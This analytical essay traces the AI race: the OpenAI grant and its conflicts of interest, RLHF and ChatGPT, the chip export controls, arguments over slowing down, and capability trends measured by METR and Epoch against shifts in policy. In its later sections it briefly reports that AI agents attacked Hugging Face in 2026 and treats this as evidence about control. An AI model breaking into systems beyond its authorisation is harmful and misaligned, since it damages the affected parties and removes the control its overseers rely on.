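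The model leaves out the kind of team that safety-minded founders hoped to build, one that stays careful even when this makes it likely to lose. Such a team could reduce the danger by winning anyway or by getting its competitors to copy its precautions. If it cuts its precautions to keep up, it has only added another competitor to the race.

### A grant and a training method

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with this larger proposal. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work its money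 would pay for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) objected to the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the foundation stopped publishing such disclosures by default in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, mainly to protect people's privacy. This has made it harder for outsiders to trace personal ties behind later grants.

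The grant and the ties are well documented, but their effect on the race is not. OpenAI probably did not depend on the money. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* recalled Altman's attitude as being that the foundation was welcome to join in, with no hard feelings if it declined. Microsoft invested $1 billion two years after the grant. The grant may have mattered more because it made OpenAI respectable to people who worried about AI and might otherwise have refused to work there. The same participant thought it very difficult to establish what difference a single director makes. That difficulty also makes it hard to credit the board seat with improving safety.

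Christiano's research may have mattered more. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. RLHF was meant as a step towards systems that do what people want, but such systems are also easier to sell. Christiano defended this work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In a comment on it, a critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and guessed that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have.

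ChatGPT did alarm Google, which hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard. But the $10 billion figure is only a guess, and the importance of RLHF is disputed. Christiano thought that, at the time, training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. A reply in the same discussion argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's work. So it is plausible that safety research brought ChatGPT's release forward, perhaps by months, but nobody has shown by how much.

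### The people behind the chip controls

Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces the main work on the October 2022 export controls to several people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. They included Jason Matheny, the former existential risk researcher on Eric Schmidt's commission. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, two others in the group, became technology advisers at the White House. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND. It also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Joe Biden's presidency.

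These links are real, but they do not show that fear of a rival's AGI produced the controls. People who work at a think tank do not necessarily share its funder's beliefs, and Schmidt's commission, most of whose members had no such links, had already recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The government's stated reasons were military, and by Transformer's own account AGI became a common worry among senior officials only later. Officials such as Matheny may have understood earlier than others how much advanced AI depends on chips, which could have made the controls broader or earlier. That is plausible, but without internal records the claim that the community caused the policy is only an assertion.

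### The argument over slowing down

Katja Grace, who had written the notes for the 2015 reading group on *Superintelligence*, challenged her own community in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She observed that people who were willing to try building a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed slowing down as too ambitious. They told her that less careful developers abroad would win, that coordinating with the whole world was hopeless, and that asking for delay would betray friends who worked at AI companies. She thought this last objection was morally backwards, because the people endangering everyone had no right to be left alone. She also pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear energy, for safety or ethical reasons.

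Grace then tested the claim that AI was an arms race. In one of her games, each side has ten units of wealth and can pay one to build AI. If anyone builds it, both sides may lose everything. If they survive and only one side has built it, that side takes the other's ten units. With a 50% chance of disaster, each side does best by doing whatever the other does. Her payoffs imply that building is better whatever the other side does when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and worse whatever the other side does when it is above 90%. The numbers are invented, but the game illustrates how two people who agree about a rival's intentions can disagree about racing because they estimate the chance of disaster differently.

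She also used a more elaborate model to test the "better us than them" argument. In one example, your rival puts all its effort into speed, is somewhat more likely to make bad use of a safe AI, and gets half the benefit of your safety work. You still do best by working only on safety, even though this leaves you no chance of winning, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of beating it. This reasoning fails if the rival would ignore your safety work.

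In May 2023 Grace made the case to a wider public in *Time*, in "AI Is Not an Arms Race". She argued that an ordinary arms race has a human winner, but the winner of this one might be the AI. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else would. People kept objecting that companies obviously were racing. Grace (2026) replied in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can act as if they are in a race even when winning would not benefit them. In her analogy, the fact that several cities are hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates is no reason to pull in the biggest one without knowing what is inside.

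A later reviewer of Grace's 2022 essay guessed that it had been very influential, because slowing AI down became a much more common goal around that time. The reviewer had doubts about how people had pursued that goal. The disagreement also became more public. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025), Tegmark divided the community into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race at all. He reported that someone at a top company wanted to sign that month's superintelligence statement but feared for their career.

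An OpenAI employee replied that colleagues could sign without harm, but rejected the statement, arguing that "superintelligence" had no agreed definition and that a ban would push development into secrecy. Another critic complained that supporters of a ban had not worked out how to get one through American or international politics. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a response on the same forum, called the division into two camps counterproductive. One participant who had once wanted to build AI "before someone evil" did said that learning how hard alignment was had changed their mind.

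### Whether the race would have come anyway

Defenders of the community can point out that the 2013 model was not its only plain warning. In January 2016 someone emailed Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. OpenAI's founders also took precautions. Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to messages OpenAI has published.

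Businesses also had their own reasons to want AI, which did not depend on a theory of superintelligence. In 2012, two years before *Superintelligence* appeared, Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects unusually well. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. They held an auction instead, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid until Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google. Governments, too, had ordinary reasons to want AI for their armies and economies.

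The auction is good evidence that an AI industry would have grown up without the AI risk community, but weaker evidence that companies would have aimed at AGI so soon. DeepMind and OpenAI pursued AGI when most researchers thought it was far away, and Bill Gates told Altman that he doubted large language models could work. In August 2022, OpenAI showed Gates an early GPT-4 that answered 59 of 60 biology questions correctly. Google might have built similar systems anyway, since its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017. But it might have released them later or kept them inside products such as search.

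Safety-minded companies have also changed what people expect of developers. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, though Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause. If the industry had consisted only of Google, Microsoft and Baidu, its rules might have been weaker, but it might also not have needed rules until later.

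People who feared AI probably made the race between American companies start earlier and brought more companies into it. Their responsibility for the rivalry between the United States and China is much less clear, because military competition and China's industrial plans did not depend on them. Nobody can say whether the world would have been safer without them, since a slower industry led by Google alone might have been more careful, or might have left one company with a dangerous amount of power.

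The OpenAI founders' best defence is that someone else would have built the technology. Altman assumed this in May 2015, before he had OpenAI to defend, so he probably believed it. But his belief is not evidence that it was true. Stopping the development of AGI also became much harder once OpenAI had persuaded investors and competitors that it was within reach.

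## What rising capabilities did to each side's case

AI improved greatly between 2020 and 2026, and people often changed their position soon after an advance, but they drew conflicting conclusions. Calls for international institutions followed GPT-4, calls to win the AI race followed DeepSeek's R1, and calls for a slower pace followed the models of 2026. This may be because each advance changed a different belief, about how near very powerful AI is, how long a lead would last, or whether anyone can control such systems.

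### Two measures of capability

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each model about six times on every task, fits a curve relating success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

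The tasks are tidier than most jobs, and models do worse on messier work. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has few long tasks. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks would have taken a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a margin of error from under 3 hours to over 12.

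The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores are useful for comparing models, but a model that scores 150 is not necessarily 15% better than one that scores 130.

| Model and date | Time horizon | Index | Shift in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 9 seconds | None | US chip controls, October 2022 |
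| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126 | Pause letter, extinction statement and calls for international institutions, 2023 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About 6 minutes | 129 | Aschenbrenner and Altman argue for a democratic lead, June and July 2024 |
| o1-preview and o1, September and December 2024 | Slightly below R1's (o1-preview) | 143 (o1) | Amodei's entente strategy, October 2024; the "Manhattan Project-like" recommendation, November 2024 |
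| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 35 minutes | 139 | Calls to win from the Trump administration, 2025 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150 | Campaigns for red lines and a ban on superintelligence, September and October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 155 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro, spring 2026 | At least 16 hours (Mythos) | 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | Calls for pacing, July to November 2026 |

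Some of the horizons are only roughly comparable. METR measured GPT-3 on its first set of tasks, and R1 and o1-preview on another early set. The GPT-5 figure predates a March 2026 correction that lowered METR's results for recent models. The index score for GPT-4o is for a version from November 2024.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later measured a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index rose 90% faster after April 2024. It noted that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

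### Which belief each advance changed

GPT-4 mainly changed beliefs about how near human-level AI was. It could do little by itself that would take a skilled person more than a few minutes, but it passed professional exams, which gave people who had expected human-level AI in the 2050s reason to reconsider. It gave them much less evidence about the other two beliefs. No chatbot had attacked anyone, and no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 on Epoch's index until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. American companies could therefore ask for international oversight without much fear that a Chinese rival was about to overtake them, which may have made the request easier.

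R1 mattered mostly because it changed how long people expected a lead to last. It did not advance the frontier, scoring lower on Epoch's index than o1, which OpenAI had released a month before. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found it only marginally better than DeepSeek's previous model and roughly level with the leading models of September 2024. But it was 5 to 28 times cheaper to run than comparable models, depending on the supplier, and it came from China, whose best models had trailed the frontier by more than a year the previous spring.

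The same tests gave little new reason to worry about control. METR found no significant evidence that R1 could act autonomously in ways existing models could not. On a set of AI research problems, with 16 hours for each, R1 performed about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. METR concluded that R1 probably could not speed up algorithmic progress significantly. Someone who took R1 as evidence that China was close, but saw no new sign that AI might escape control, could reasonably conclude that the United States should hurry.

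By the summer of 2026, the evidence about control had changed because agents had become capable enough to break into Hugging Face, which a model like GPT-4 could hardly have done alone.

Faster progress alone supports both the dominance and the extinction doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe. If a new model persuades adherents of both that superintelligence is two years away instead of ten, those who favor dominance have less time to win the race, and those who fear extinction have less time to stop it. Only evidence about whether AI can be controlled gives either group a reason to change sides. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 illustrate the difference between faster progress and evidence about control. It dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4.6, then called for pacing seven months later, after the attack on Hugging Face.

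### How far behind the followers are

To measure China's lag, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day and calculated how long ago the American frontier had been at that level. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Epoch AI first estimated the average lag of all open-weight models, including American ones, at three months, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

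Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models then diverged. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on one widely used ranking and trailed only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That month, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads because of China's advances. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

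Seven weeks later, the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported on 27 November that the gap might reach nine months. The Commerce Department had just restricted the chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad, and one of these companies, Zhipu AI, had reportedly postponed releases as a result. American companies had also made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs.

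These figures conflict less than they seem to. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, but converting that 2.3-point gap into months requires knowing how quickly scores rise, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A strong Chinese release can also nearly close the gap for a few weeks, until the next American release. Four to nine months is a fair summary for most of 2026, but it covers only models that outsiders could test. American companies held back some of their best systems that year, so the true gap may have been wider.

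### What a lag of months is worth

If people still do most AI research, a seven-month lag is unlikely to be decisive. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the follower is about 8 points behind, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That difference is valuable to customers and perhaps to armies, but a country with GPT-5 could still defend itself against one with GPT-5.5. The gap also stays at 8 points if both sides keep improving at that rate, so the leader gains nothing by waiting.

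Now suppose that AI takes over the research once it reaches a certain level, and that progress becomes four times as fast. The leader reaches that level seven months before the follower, and in those months it makes 28 months of ordinary progress. That is about 33 points, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The lag is still seven months, but the leader and the follower now have very different technologies. If each new system also speeds up the work on the next, the capability gap keeps growing after the follower has automated its own research.

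The fourfold figure is invented. More than half the experts in the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite thought there was at least an even chance that technology in general would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the follower might steal or copy the leader's system, and a shortage of chips could slow them both.

### How much AI research AI does

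The companies' own figures show a rapid increase in AI capabilities. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software that May. In September it said that Claude, under human supervision, had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

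None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time, and running experiments and deciding what to try next take the rest. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would only go twice as fast. METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year is more relevant and comes from outside the company, although METR saw only part of the evidence.

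There is also evidence against a large acceleration. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that the agents' judgement lags behind their programming ability.

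Epoch's index had also risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no sign that automated research had made it steeper. Reasoning models and new training methods are a more ordinary explanation for the speed-up that Epoch found earlier that year. Still, Amodei dated the latest acceleration to about the summer of 2026, which may be too recent to appear in a two-year trend, and the index leaves out unreleased models. Automated research is probably helping the leading companies, but nobody has shown publicly that it is producing the runaway progress that would make a lead of months decisive.

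### Which shifts capability explains

Some advance in AI came shortly before almost any change of position, so timing alone is weak evidence that the advance caused the change. Between 5 February and 23 April 2026, American companies released at least seven leading models, so almost anything a politician or executive said that spring came within weeks of a release. The table contains only a handful of shifts, and other events happened at the same time. For example, R1 appeared on the day Trump took office, and GPT-4 arrived when ChatGPT was already famous. Many of the statements were also written to win a contract, votes or lighter regulation, and people can use a new model to justify a position they already hold. The case that an advance changed someone's position is stronger when the advance bears on the particular belief that changed, and when the speaker named it as a reason.

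The 2023 calls meet this standard fairly well. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and many who spoke up that year had not campaigned for international control before. The 2026 calls for pacing meet it best, because Amodei cited both faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents, and both were relevant to whether anyone could stay in control.

Rising capabilities explain the case for a democratic lead less well. METR's time horizon rose only from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about six for GPT-4o, and Aschenbrenner and Altman made their arguments before the first reasoning models came out. Aschenbrenner was extrapolating from earlier progress, so his expectations about capability clearly mattered, but no new jump explains why he and Altman both turned to the contest with China in the summer of 2024. Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute, who campaigned in autumn 2025, had wanted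 to stop dangerous AI long before GPT-5, and better models probably did more to win them an audience than to change their minds.

Politics explains the American government's shifts better than rising capabilities do. Officials justified the 2022 chip controls by pointing to weapons and supercomputers, at a time when the best language models could manage only tasks that take a person seconds. Trump had promised to remove limits on AI before anyone in Washington was discussing R1, though R1 made his case more urgent. Altman's reversal on licensing also fits a political explanation better. He asked for a licensing agency after GPT-4 came out. By May 2025, when he opposed requiring approval before release, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours, more than 30 times as long as GPT-4's. If rising capabilities had been driving his view, he should have wanted more regulation.
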